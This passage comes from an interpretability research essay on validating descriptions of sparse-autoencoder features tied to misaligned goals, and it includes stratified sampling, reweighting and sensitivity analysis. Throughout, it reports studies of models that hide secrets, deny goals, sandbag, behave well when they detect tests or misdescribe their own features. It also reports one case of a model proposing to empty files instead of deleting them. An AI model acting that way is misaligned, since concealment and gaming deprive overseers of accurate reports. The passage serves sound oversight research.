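3. Find the highest strength for each feature at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent. Keep the ten features with the strongest effect.
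4. Work out what these ten features represent.

This search depends on already having prompts that reveal the bad behaviour. When Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking with only the fine-tuning data, the four most important features still ranked between 45th and 73rd, but two of the ten fell outside the top 1,000.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also looks for changes in a model's internal representations during training. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, features related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", became active more often as post-training went on. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that such features were active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

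### How well the labels are supported

Templeton and colleagues' most careful check was of a feature for errors in code. It fired on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in Python. It also fired on this mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It stayed inactive on "turn rihgt" in an English sentence and fired on division by zero, where nothing is misspelt, so it was not responding to spelling mistakes in general. When the researchers amplified it, Claude invented an error message for correct code. Each test ruled out a plausible wrong label, which random inactive passages rarely do.

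The published evidence on features related to deception and power-seeking consists mainly of strongly activating texts and steering experiments. Descriptions seem more accurate when checked only against the strongest texts. In one steering experiment, amplifying the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed activation made Claude plan to lie to the user, but the feature may not have this effect at its usual strength. Templeton and colleagues also had trouble measuring how reliably features activate on texts that fit their descriptions, and they note that this gets harder for more abstract features.

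The evidence for feature #10 in GPT-4o, the "toxic persona" feature, is broader. In web text it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about shooting at mansions. In chats it fires on offensive passages and jailbreaks. Amplifying it makes GPT-4o answer like a comic villain. Wang and colleagues also compared its peak activation on jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character with its peak activation on other jailbreaks. In a random pair with one of each, the activation was higher on the character prompt 93% of the time. This is much better evidence than the 96% from the same test against ordinary requests, because the jailbreaks are more alike.

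The labels of the other nine features are less useful as warnings. The table gives five of the ten, with a description based on activating texts and some of the tokens that each feature's direction promotes:

| Feature | Description | Promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships | killing, attackers, executions |
| #89 | Satirical bad advice | align, preferably, mission |
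| #249 | Understatement in fiction | casually, harmless, accident |
| #401 | Mixed fiction and narration | liberated, rehabilitation, otherwise |
| #573 | First-person prose and dialogue | relish, joy, embrace |

An overseer looking for signs of misalignment would notice a feature labeled "toxic speech" but probably skip one labeled "first-person prose", although amplifying either feature made GPT-4o more misaligned. The promoted tokens are informative for feature #10 but useless for feature #89, whose activating texts are much clearer. These cases give only mixed support to the idea that goal-relevant features are easier to describe by their effects on the output.

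The main check on the evaluation features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was to suppress them. Transformer reports that the model then mentioned being tested much less often, and that misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, though the model remained at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. Random directions also changed behaviour in the jailbreak audit described earlier, so this result supports the labels only to the extent that random directions have less effect.

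*White-Box Interpretability*, part of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a newer case, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It was active on words like "dishonest" while the model was proposing to empty files instead of deleting them. The label is plausible, but it does not settle whether the feature represents an assessment of the model's own conduct or responds to the vocabulary of wrongdoing wherever it occurs. Inserting "dishonest" into unrelated text would help to distinguish the two.

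### Where the features fall on the four properties

For the Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o features, the evidence on the four properties is uneven:

| Property | What researchers have observed | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | All come from the middle layer, where the researchers trained their SAEs | Whether late layers contain as many goal-relevant features |
| Abstractness | Many persona features track properties of long passages, and a feature for backdoors in code also responds to pictures of hidden cameras | Their nonlocality compared with other features in the same layer |
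| Firing rate | Averages for whole dictionaries | The rate of each feature, in web text and in conversations |
| Number of meanings | The activating texts are varied | Whether one description covers them all |

Goal-relevant features resemble the hard cases most clearly in their abstractness. Wang and colleagues note that many of the persona features activate on tokens with no obvious connection to what the features represent. Feature #10 often activates most strongly on words other than the most telling ones. Fuzzing and simulation would therefore underrate even a correct description, as they may for the slow features of Luo and colleagues.

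Dictionary averages give a rough idea of the firing rates. The GPT-4o SAE uses 64 of its 2.1 million features on each token, so the average feature fires on about one token in 33,000. Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs had fewer than 300 active features per token, so the average feature fired on fewer than one token in 3,400 in the smallest dictionary, which contains the secrecy feature, and fewer than one in 40,000 in the largest, which contains the feature for treacherous turns. Individual features can be far from these averages.

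A feature that fires on one token in 33,000 would fire about 300 times in 10 million tokens. But if it stays active over long passages and fires 50 times per document, those firings come from only six documents.

### Rare in web text, common in conversations

A feature can be rare in web text and still fire often in the model's own conversations. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on data without any dialogues in the format Claude uses with its users, but one feature that responds to dialogue and assistants in web text still fired robustly on prompts in that format. When the researchers set it to minus two times its maximum, Claude answered "Who are you?" by calling itself a person. Hua's report that the evaluation features became more active during post-training also suggests that a feature's frequency in web text can differ from its frequency in the model's conversations.

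Suppose a feature fires on one token in 100,000 of web text and one in 200 of a model's own transcripts. Ten million tokens of web text would contain about 100 firings, while one million tokens of transcripts would contain about 5,000. A shortage of examples for this feature would come from searching web text instead of transcripts.

According to *Section 4b*, from the same unofficial summary, Anthropic's automated pipeline for Mythos Preview identified features for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress, and periodically sampled transcripts from post-training. It flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile, including episodes of manipulation and bypassing security. A percentile threshold always flags something, so a flag is a reason to read the transcript but doesn't confirm the feature's label.

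Even with transcripts, a rare feature can be hard to explain, since an SAE trained on web text may have learned an imprecise direction for it. A label written from web text can also fit that text but miss what the feature does in the model. For example, "Dialogue and assistants" fits the web examples of the Claude feature but gives little hint that the feature helps maintain the model's persona. Transcripts can instead be too narrow, because they may all come from similar tasks. An explainer given only coding sessions could describe a feature for concealment as "file operations".

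### What steering adds

Strong effects on behaviour are another argument against treating goal-relevant features as hard cases, because they give an explainer something to describe even when the activating texts are confusing. They also make the features easier to find. Templeton and colleagues traced how Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect. The top ten from a gradient-based estimate, which takes less compute than removing features, included eight of them. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows how to find influential features without relying on their labels or activation strength.

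You can't tell much about how easy a feature is to describe from the size of its effect, though. First-person narration has a strong enough effect to rank among the ten GPT-4o features, but its description doesn't explain why it should produce malice.

Steering is also more convincing when it removes a behaviour than when it creates one. The GPT-4o results include both. Suppressing the toxic persona feature reduced misalignment in models that had become misaligned, so the feature was contributing to their behaviour at its usual strength. Amplifying the feature in the original model made the model better at predicting the incorrect advice used for fine-tuning, which may explain why the training activated the feature.

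### Selection bias

Case studies make goal-relevant features look easier to explain than they are, because researchers tend to find and publish the features they can explain. Let *q* be the share of goal-relevant features with a correct description. If a feature with a correct description is published with probability *p*ᵣ, and one with a wrong description with probability *p*ᵥ, the share of correct descriptions among published features is

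$$\frac{q\,p_r}{q\,p_r + (1-q)\,p_v}$$

Suppose there are 100 goal-relevant features and 40 have correct descriptions. If researchers publish half of these 40 and 5% of the other 60, the literature will contain 23 features, 20 of them with correct descriptions. The published success rate will be 87%, more than twice the true rate of 40%.

This bias is likely to be strong in a search by label. Such a search would miss a feature that drives deception but is labeled "formal correspondence." It can also return features that represent deception as a topic but have no role in the model's own conduct.

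This problem affects the GPT-4o search less, because the researchers chose the ten features by their effects and interpreted them afterwards. The uninformative labels among the ten are therefore especially valuable evidence. Still, ten features are too few for a useful estimate of how often a label would alert an overseer. If seven of the ten labels were good enough, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 35% to 93%. The procedure also favours features whose effects are obvious to a model that grades answers for malice. It would probably have missed a feature that made the model slightly less forthcoming.

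Even with selection bias, a single well-tested feature from the case studies is enough to refute the claim that goal-relevant features can never be described, but not to estimate how often they can be.

### Goals spread over many features

Descriptions of individual features can all be correct and still fail to reveal a goal. Templeton and colleagues give an example in which features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, though neither label mentions it. Similarly, a tendency to make users dependent on the model might consist of features for flattery, reassurance and understatement.

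Some evidence suggests that misalignment is spread out like this. Wang and colleagues found that amplifying the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could cause factual errors. Models fine-tuned on different data showed different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no mixture matched the effects of any single feature.

The best reply is that an overseer may not need a complete description to notice a problem. Among the fine-tuned models in the main comparison, how much the toxic persona feature's activation increased perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The feature's activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. It rose too in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which also scored zero but had become more deceptive.

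However, an overseer who relies on one feature could miss some misaligned responses. Some models trained on human-written answers gave such responses with little activation of the toxic persona feature. Wang and colleagues found that these responses were closely tied to general incoherence, so this may be a different problem, but an overseer would want to know about it too.

Another approach describes the combined effect of all the features at once. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, mixed with ordinary chats. They asked each model and its original version for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and had an activation oracle describe the difference. An auditing agent used these descriptions to try to work out what the fine-tuning had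 been about.

The average score was 2 out of 5, about the same as for an earlier method. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the subject, such as finance, but missed what matters most to an overseer, that the advice was bad. But only one of the six models had become broadly misaligned, and Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher scores were attainable.

### Goals without a feature or a word

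A goal may have no feature in the dictionary. This can happen even with concepts the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but its largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. A dictionary trained on the base model might also miss a goal that developed only during long post-training. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the base model because they expected the important representations to develop in pretraining. This worked for emergent misalignment because villains and sarcastic advisers are common in web text. For goals that develop only in long post-training, they suggest crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two versions of a model together.

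Researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on activations from labelled examples without needing a dictionary. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used probes to detect evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the probes also worked on different evaluation and deployment prompts. The paper also used probes and SAE features to uncover sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

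Probes require examples of what the researcher is looking for, and these are hard to get when the goal is unknown. Directions built from only a few examples may also be hard to interpret. Templeton and colleagues built some by subtracting activations on contrasting prompts, and could not interpret any from the texts that activated them.

A goal might also involve a concept for which people have no ready word. The closest known case is a model trained on the board game Othello. It represents whether the piece on each square belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, although researchers initially assumed that it represented the piece's color. An explainer that saw only positions with Black to move would describe the feature for the current player's pieces as "black piece". That description would score perfectly on similar positions but fail whenever it was White's turn.

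In this case, ordinary language was enough once somebody thought of the right categories. A stranger concept might need a paragraph of explanation, or a list of examples and exceptions. If even that failed to predict the feature's activations, the overseer could at least tell from poor scores on every test that the feature remained unexplained.

### Models that misreport

Self-explanation introduces a risk unrelated to a feature's depth, abstractness, rarity or number of meanings. A model that has learned to deny a goal might also give false descriptions of the features connected with it, while describing other features correctly. If such features are few, overall accuracy would hardly change. Testing additional features unrelated to the goal, even very difficult ones, would not expose the problem, and neither would reweighting the results.

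Researchers study this kind of concealment with auditing games, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). According to Karvonen and colleagues, these games use models fine-tuned to have knowledge or behaviour that ordinary prompts do not reveal. Because the researchers know what is hidden, they can measure whether a tool uncovers it.

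Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on several such models. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B give hints about a secret word but never say it. Other Gemma models answer in ways that fit a user of one gender but deny knowing the user's gender. A version of Llama 3.3 70B decodes a hidden instruction in its prompt and follows it without disclosing it. The models gave harmless answers to prompts that requested the secret, and the oracle received the activations from those prompts.

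The oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, and the best earlier method based on the model's internals did so 4% of the time. For the hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. A much simpler method was competitive. It has the model continue a text such as "The secret is...", and the oracles matched or beat it on only two of the three tasks. The oracles also answered confidently when they were wrong. These tests used whole activations and small, known secrets, so they show that some concealed information is readable, but not how accurately a model would describe a single goal-relevant feature.

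One precaution against misreporting could be to explain features with an earlier copy of the model or with a different model. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle from the original model, before the secret-keeping training, and then applied it to the fine-tuned version. This precaution would lose little accuracy, at least on ordinary features, because Li and colleagues' larger Llama explainer did almost as well as the target model's own copy. It fails if the earlier copy already had the same tendency to misreport.

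An overseer can also test a suspicious description without trusting the model that wrote it. If the model describes a concealment feature as "polite phrasing", newly written polite texts should fail to activate the feature. Finding texts that do activate it is harder. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that models may recognise many prompts in existing deception datasets as tests. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a concealment feature might rarely activate on these prompts. Transcripts from ordinary use avoid this problem, but an overseer usually doesn't know which ones contain concealment.

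## Building a validation set that supports inference about goals

Any accuracy figure for goal-relevant features has to be carried over from features that researchers can check. A validation designed for this has seven steps:

1. Define the target features and the text on which firing counts.
2. Sort features into strata without reading their descriptions.
3. Draw extra features from the rare strata.
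4. Establish whether each description is right, without relying on existing labels.
5. Report accuracy for each stratum.
6. Reweight the results to the mix of strata expected among goal-relevant features.
7. Calculate how much the answer would change if the assumptions were wrong.

### Defining the target features and the text

The term "goal-relevant" is too vague for counting features. A usable definition needs to specify the model version, layer and dictionary, along with a test for which features qualify. For example, a feature might qualify if suppressing it changes the rate of deception in a fixed set of transcripts by at least five percentage points. The test should measure effects on behaviour, because a test based on labels would miss goal-relevant features that are mislabelled.

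Researchers also need to decide which error rate to estimate. Suppose that 40 of 100 goal-relevant features have labels that would alert an overseer, and that ten harmless features do too. An alarming label is right 80% of the time, but 60% of the goal-relevant features go unnoticed. The procedure described here estimates how often goal-relevant features have correct descriptions, which bears on how many go unnoticed but not on how often an alarming label is right.

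A feature can be rare in web text and common in a model's conversations, so its firing rate should be reported with the mixture of texts used to measure it. That mixture is best split into three parts, one for sorting features into strata, one for writing descriptions and one for testing them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate articles for writing and testing descriptions, with about 500,000 tokens for each, and tests each description on up to 50 activating passages. A feature must fire about once every 10,000 tokens to supply 50 passages from a set that size.

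### Choosing the strata

In a hypothetical dictionary, features that fire on fewer than one token in 50,000 might count as rare, and the quarter of features in each layer with the highest nonlocality might count as abstract. Combining the two splits gives four strata. Both measurements come from activations and gradients, so a wrong label cannot put a feature in the wrong stratum. The measurements will contain some error, but it does less harm if researchers measure goal-relevant features and all others on the same text with the same number of examples.

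Each added property multiplies the number of strata. Splitting four strata by three bands of depth, and again by whether a feature has one meaning or several, would give 24 strata, and 200 features in each would mean checking 4,800 descriptions. Multilevel regression can reduce this work by estimating accuracy in a small stratum partly from similar strata, but the estimates are reliable only to the extent that those strata are in fact similar.

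A property needs its own strata only if it affects accuracy and is distributed differently among goal-relevant features. If all the target features are in the middle layer, the validation can sample from that layer and ignore depth. Influence on the output may matter more, since the definition above selects influential features. *Massive Activations* has a simple design for this, comparing the 100 features whose removal does the most damage with 100 active features chosen at random.

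### Sampling enough hard features

The table gives the true accuracies in the invented dictionary, along with the margins of error from two samples. The 95% margin for a stratum with accuracy *a* and *n* checked features is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

| Stratum | Accuracy | Share of all features | Features in a random sample of 150 | Margin in that sample | Margin with 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
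| Concrete, common | 0.85 | 0.55 | 83 | ±0.08 | ±0.05 |
| Concrete, rare | 0.65 | 0.20 | 30 | ±0.17 | ±0.07 |
| Abstract, common | 0.60 | 0.15 | 22 | ±0.20 | ±0.07 |
| Abstract, rare | 0.35 | 0.10 | 15 | ±0.24 | ±0.07 |

Most features in a random sample come from the stratum that matters least for inferences about goals. With only 15 abstract, rare features, the usual formula for a confidence interval is rough. The Wilson interval works better for small samples, but if five of the 15 descriptions were right, it would still range from 15% to 58% accuracy.

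Researchers would have to measure the firing rate and nonlocality of about 2,000 randomly chosen features to get 200 in the last stratum, which takes computing time but no human judgement. They would then check 200 descriptions from each stratum, or 800 in total. Li and colleagues also sampled equally from each stratum, but their only strata were layers.

### Ground truth from functions of known form

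Researchers can avoid relying on machine-written labels by building what the explainer has to describe. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote more than 2,000 functions for *FIND* and had language models work out what each one does. Of these, 140 score how closely a word relates to a concept such as plants, and 60 respond to either of two concepts. Others have exceptions; one returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia.

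For functions like these, an evaluator model reads the description and three examples, then picks the example that fits. Guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4 scored 0.56 on the concept functions when it chose its own test words, and 0.89 when it received ten words, two of them related to the concept. When choosing its own, it tended to begin with simple words such as "apple" and "car", which are no help in identifying a function for arachnids.

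GPT-4 is an old model, so the gap between the two scores matters more than their level. The gap suggests that an explainer can fail on a narrow concept simply because it never finds an example. Researchers can test this directly with functions of known form by varying how rare the trigger is while keeping everything else the same. However, the concept functions take single words, so none can depend on meaning spread over a passage. Validating abstract features would require new functions, such as one that returns 1 when somebody in a passage breaks a promise.

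Artificial activations give another kind of known answer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate data from features that overlap, occur together and form hierarchies, and record when each one is active. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses 92 classification tasks on artificial data, and separates underlying features that the SAE covers from those it does not. Such data can be used to measure how often an SAE misses or blurs a rare feature, but not to check whether a description is right, because the artificial features have no meaning to describe.

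### Ground truth from models with known goals

Models trained to have a particular hidden goal come closest to the target. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. Further training made the models much less likely to admit to the behaviour. An investigator agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

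With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned it from example conversations. Showing the agent SAE features helped little on any type of model.

These figures do not measure the accuracy of feature descriptions, since an agent may ignore or misread a correct description. To use such a model for validation, researchers could search it much as Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o, starting with the features whose activation changed during training. They would then suppress these features and label as goal-relevant those whose suppression weakened the hidden behaviour.

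Each description of these features needs separate marks for whether it is correct and whether it would alert an overseer, since a label like "first-person prose" can be correct without alerting the overseer.

### Human marking and interventions

For most features, people will have to judge the descriptions. They should see passages that activate the feature and passages that don't, but not be told the feature's stratum, which explainer wrote the description, or whether anyone suspects the feature is connected to a goal. Researchers should also mix in decoys, which are descriptions taken from other features in the same stratum.

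Decoys make it possible to correct for careless or generous marking. Let *h* be the share of correct descriptions that the markers accept, measured on features with known answers, and *f* the share of decoys that they accept. If they accept a share *m* of the real descriptions, the estimated accuracy is

$$a = \frac{m-f}{h-f}$$

Suppose markers accept 90% of correct descriptions and 20% of decoys. In the invented dictionary, they would accept 79.5% of descriptions in the easiest stratum and 44.5% in the hardest. The correction recovers the true accuracies of 85% and 35%. Without it, the difference between the strata would appear to be 35 points instead of 50.

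Marking errors matter even more when people judge whether a rare concept appears in each input. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured an error rate of about 13% among paid raters of images, even for clear concepts such as lizards. If a concept appears in 1% of images, an image that one such rater marks "yes" has only a 6% chance of containing it. If three out of three raters say "yes", the chance rises to 75%, provided their errors are independent.

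They calculated these probabilities with Bayes' rule, which needed about a fifth as many ratings as simpler ways of combining ratings. Choosing the most informative images gave a further 30-fold reduction. Together, these changes cut the study's estimated cost from $108,000 to $720, or from about $600 to $4 per description. Text would probably cost more to rate, because reading a long passage takes longer than looking at a picture.

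Language models can do part of the marking if one model writes each description and a different one tests it. In *Massive Activations*, two models from different companies, Qwen and Mistral, each test the other's descriptions. Both models can still make the same mistake, so people should also check a sample from every stratum.

Validating descriptions of goal-relevant features also requires interventions, since whether a feature is goal-relevant depends on what it does. Markers can read a description, predict how the output will change when researchers suppress the feature, and compare the prediction with the result. Repeating the test with random directions and decoy descriptions shows how many predictions would come true by chance.

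Scores for describing a feature's inputs and its effects on the output should be reported separately, because a combined score would hide differences between them. In *From Input to Output*, descriptions of layer-0 features scored 0.96 both at covering the texts that activate the feature and at excluding similar texts that don't. Before revision, the score for describing effects on the output was only 0.23 in layer 0, compared with 0.47 in layer 24.

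### Reporting each stratum

For every stratum, researchers should report how many features they drew, how many they could test, and the accuracy with its margin of error. The reporting checklist in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* adds the corpus, the method of choosing examples, the number of independent draws, the explainer's version and a measure of stability.

The usual measure of stability is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

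$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

*Building Fast* treats values below 0.5 as poor. When the researchers drew new activating examples from the same corpus, the value for detection scores was 0.18 in a small Pythia model and 0.07 in the open model Apertus-8B, so most of the variation in a single run was noise.

Averages were much steadier, with the mean detection score for Pythia staying between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora. To judge single features, researchers would need to average several draws. If errors in separate draws are independent, raising the intraclass correlation from 0.18 to 0.75 would require averaging about 14 draws per feature. That may be practical for a few suspicious features but not for a whole dictionary.

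### Reweighting to a goal-like mix

Suppose that only 5% of goal-relevant features are concrete and common, 5% are concrete and rare, 40% are abstract and common, and 50% are abstract and rare. Averaging the accuracies over all features and over the goal-like mix gives

$$0.55(0.85)+0.20(0.65)+0.15(0.60)+0.10(0.35)\approx 0.72$$

$$0.05(0.85)+0.05(0.65)+0.40(0.60)+0.50(0.35)= 0.49$$

Overall accuracy falls from 72% to 49% only because more of the features come from the hard strata.

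Survey statisticians call this calculation post-stratification when they sort people into groups after sampling them. If a poll reaches too many pensioners, they weight each age group by its share of the electorate. In machine learning, the corresponding problem is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. The correction gives each observation the weight

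$$\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{sample}}(x)}$$

where *x* stands for the measured properties. Oikarinen and colleagues use the same ratio to undo the effect of showing raters an unrepresentative selection of images.

In a random sample of features, each abstract, rare feature would get a weight of 0.50/0.10 = 5, and each concrete, common one a weight of 0.09. When a few observations have such large weights, the estimate becomes imprecise. The effective sample size is roughly

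$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\sum_s w_s^2/p_s}$$

where *w*ₛ is the stratum's share among goal-relevant features and *p*ₛ its share in the sample. For the random sample of 150, this gives about 42, and the estimate of 49% has a margin of about 15 points. With 200 features from each stratum, the margin is about 4 points.

If the goal-like mix were known, the most efficient design would sample each stratum in proportion to *w*ₛ√(*a*ₛ(1 − *a*ₛ)). With 150 features, that would take about 6, 7, 62 and 75 from the four strata and give a margin of error of 8 points. Equal samples are safer, because six features are too few to estimate accuracy reliably in the easiest stratum and the goal-like mix is usually a guess.

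Researchers could estimate the mix from features found through their effects, like the ten persona features in GPT-4o. If five of ten such features were abstract and rare, the true share of abstract, rare features could be from about 24% to 76%. If the concrete strata stay at 5% each and the abstract, common stratum makes up the rest, the estimated accuracy would fall from 56% at the low end of that range to 42% at the high end. This uncertainty is larger than the sampling margin from 800 checked descriptions, so finding more features by their effects would help more than checking more descriptions.

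### The two assumptions

Reweighting requires overlap, which means that every stratum containing goal-relevant features also contains features with checked descriptions:

$$w_s > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; n_s > 0$$

It also requires equal accuracy within each stratum. If *G* is 1 for a goal-relevant feature and 0 for any other,

$$P(\text{correct}\mid s, G=1) = P(\text{correct}\mid s, G=0)$$

Research on transportability, the study of when a result from one population holds in another, gives a way to examine this assumption. Researchers list every way goal-relevant features might differ from other features, then identify which differences could affect the accuracy of a description. The strata have to account for all the differences identified in that second step. The assumption fails, for example, if a model misreports only the features connected with its goal.

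Experiments with implanted behaviours suggest that accuracy may depend on how a model acquired its goal. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as bad medical advice or false facts about baking. The difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations indicated the subject of the training, even on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. An agent with this information identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models. Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect.

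In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared training methods while holding the strength of the behaviour nearly constant. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. In almost every group, the models showed the quirk at rates within about six percentage points of a reference model's. But four interpretability methods revealed the quirk much more easily after some training methods than after others.

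The quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers worked them into the model's original post-training than when they added them afterwards. They were usually much harder to detect in models trained on another model's responses. Szablewski and colleagues got little valid signal from SAEs and left them out of the main results, so the experiment doesn't directly test feature descriptions. It does show that success at detecting one kind of implanted goal may not carry over to another, let alone to an unintended goal. A validation that uses such models should include several training methods and report the results for each separately.

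Researchers can test the equal-accuracy assumption within these models by pairing each goal-relevant feature with one from the same stratum that is not goal-relevant. Markers then judge both descriptions without knowing which is which. In the abstract, rare stratum, about 175 features of each kind would give a margin of error of 10 percentage points on the difference in accuracy.

An easier check is to predict the accuracy of explanations for a group of features that people can judge, then measure it. Features for the motives of fictional characters would suit this, because many are probably abstract and rare but the story often states the motive. If reweighting the results for all the other features predicts 58% and the measured accuracy is 41%, something the strata don't capture makes these features harder to describe. It could also affect explanations of features for a model's own goals.

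### Sensitivity to an unmeasured penalty

Suppose that descriptions of goal-relevant features are less accurate than those of other features in the two abstract strata, by the same number of points in each. Since 90% of the goal-like mix is abstract, a penalty of δ lowers the overall estimate by 0.9δ:

| Penalty in the abstract strata | Accuracy for goal-relevant features |
|---|---|
| −10 points (goal-relevant features are easier) | 58% |
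| None | 49% |
| 10 points | 40% |
| 20 points | 31% |

Checking more ordinary features narrows the sampling margin but doesn't help estimate the penalty. The range of penalties therefore has to come from another source, such as the matched comparison in models with known goals.

Another way to choose a plausible penalty is to think of a property that the strata leave out. If this property lowers accuracy by *d*, and is present in a share *u* of goal-relevant features and *v* of the other features in the stratum, then

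$$\delta = d(u-v)$$

For example, some features fire on words that give no hint of what the feature represents. Suppose this lowers accuracy by 30 points and applies to 60% of goal-relevant features but 20% of the others. The penalty is then 12 points, and the overall estimate falls to 38%.

Readers can also use the table to find the largest penalty an overseer's plan can tolerate. A plan that needs at least 40% of the descriptions to be right can tolerate a penalty of 10 points but not much more. Someone who disagrees with the conclusion then has to argue that the penalty is larger, and can propose a way to test that.

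### What an empty stratum rules out

If no descriptions of abstract, rare features have been checked, accuracy is unknown for half of the goal-like mix. The other three strata contribute 31.5 percentage points to overall accuracy, so it could be anywhere from 31.5%, if every description in the unchecked stratum is wrong, to 81.5%, if every one is right.

Some common calculations hide this gap. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 gives an accuracy of 63%, but this assumes that the missing features are as easy to explain as the rest. A regression could instead assume that the effects of rarity and abstractness add up. Rarity lowers accuracy by 20 points among concrete features, so the regression would predict 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 for the abstract, rare stratum and 51.5% overall. This is close to the true accuracy in the invented dictionary, but only because the two effects are nearly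 additive there.

A weaker assumption can still narrow the range. If abstract features are no easier to describe when they are rare, accuracy in the missing stratum is at most 60%, and overall accuracy is between 31.5% and 61.5%. Getting a single number would require collecting more text or finding rare features whose correct explanations are known in advance.

None of these figures covers goals that have no feature in the dictionary, since there is no description to be right or wrong.

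### Common failures and their signs

Wrong reference labels are probably more common in the hard strata, which can exaggerate the measured difference in accuracy between strata. If a correct description never matches a wrong label, and labels are wrong for 10% of features in the easiest stratum and 40% in the hardest, true accuracies of 85% and 35% would be measured as 76.5% and 21%.

When several explainers agree with one another but not with the label, the label may be wrong. *DECODE* (2026) collects descriptions of each feature from three language models and calculates how closely the descriptions agree. Researchers could use such a measure to decide which labels to check by hand, although all three models may make the same mistake.

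Features that are nearly copies of each other make a sample look larger than it is. With clusters of *m* similar features whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

If 200 features form 40 clusters of five and ρ is 0.5, they provide as much information as about 67 independent features, and the margin in the hardest stratum grows from 7 points to 11. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, about 25% of the ten most dominant features in standard SAEs had a near-duplicate among the top quarter of features by dominance. Features with similar directions also tended to have similar descriptions.

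Repeated descriptions and high cosine similarity between features' directions are signs that a validation set contains near-duplicate features. Researchers can sample one feature from each cluster of near-duplicates, or calculate the margin of error by resampling whole clusters. If the explainer learned from labelled features, they should also keep each cluster entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, so that the explainer cannot copy the label of a near-duplicate.

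Strata chosen after seeing the results can produce spurious differences. If researchers try 20 unrelated ways of dividing the features, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference by luck. Oddly specific cut-offs are a warning sign, as is a difference that disappears with new features. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing down the strata and cut-offs before marking begins, and by developing the method on separate data. Sheshadri and colleagues used separate data when they built their auditing tools, comparing designs on only 12 of their models, with six of the behaviours.

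Dropping features that rarely or never fire is the easiest failure to overlook. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an average interpretability score over 100 random features, but samples them only from features that passed filters for activation strength and number of contexts. In *Building Fast*, requiring ten activating examples removed 51% of the features from Apertus-8B. The choice of corpus also mattered. Of the sampled Pythia features, 258 fired at least once on the Pile, but only 215 did on Wikipedia.

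Suppose that half of the abstract, rare features in the invented dictionary fire too rarely to test. Descriptions are right for 55% of the testable half and 15% of the rest, so the average is still 35%. A validation that drops the untested half would give 55% for the stratum instead of 35%, and 59% for goal-relevant features instead of 49%. A gap between the number of features drawn and the number scored is a sign of this problem, especially if the gap is larger in some strata than in others. The accuracy for goal-relevant features can be bounded between 45%, if all the untested descriptions are wrong, and 70%, if they are all right.
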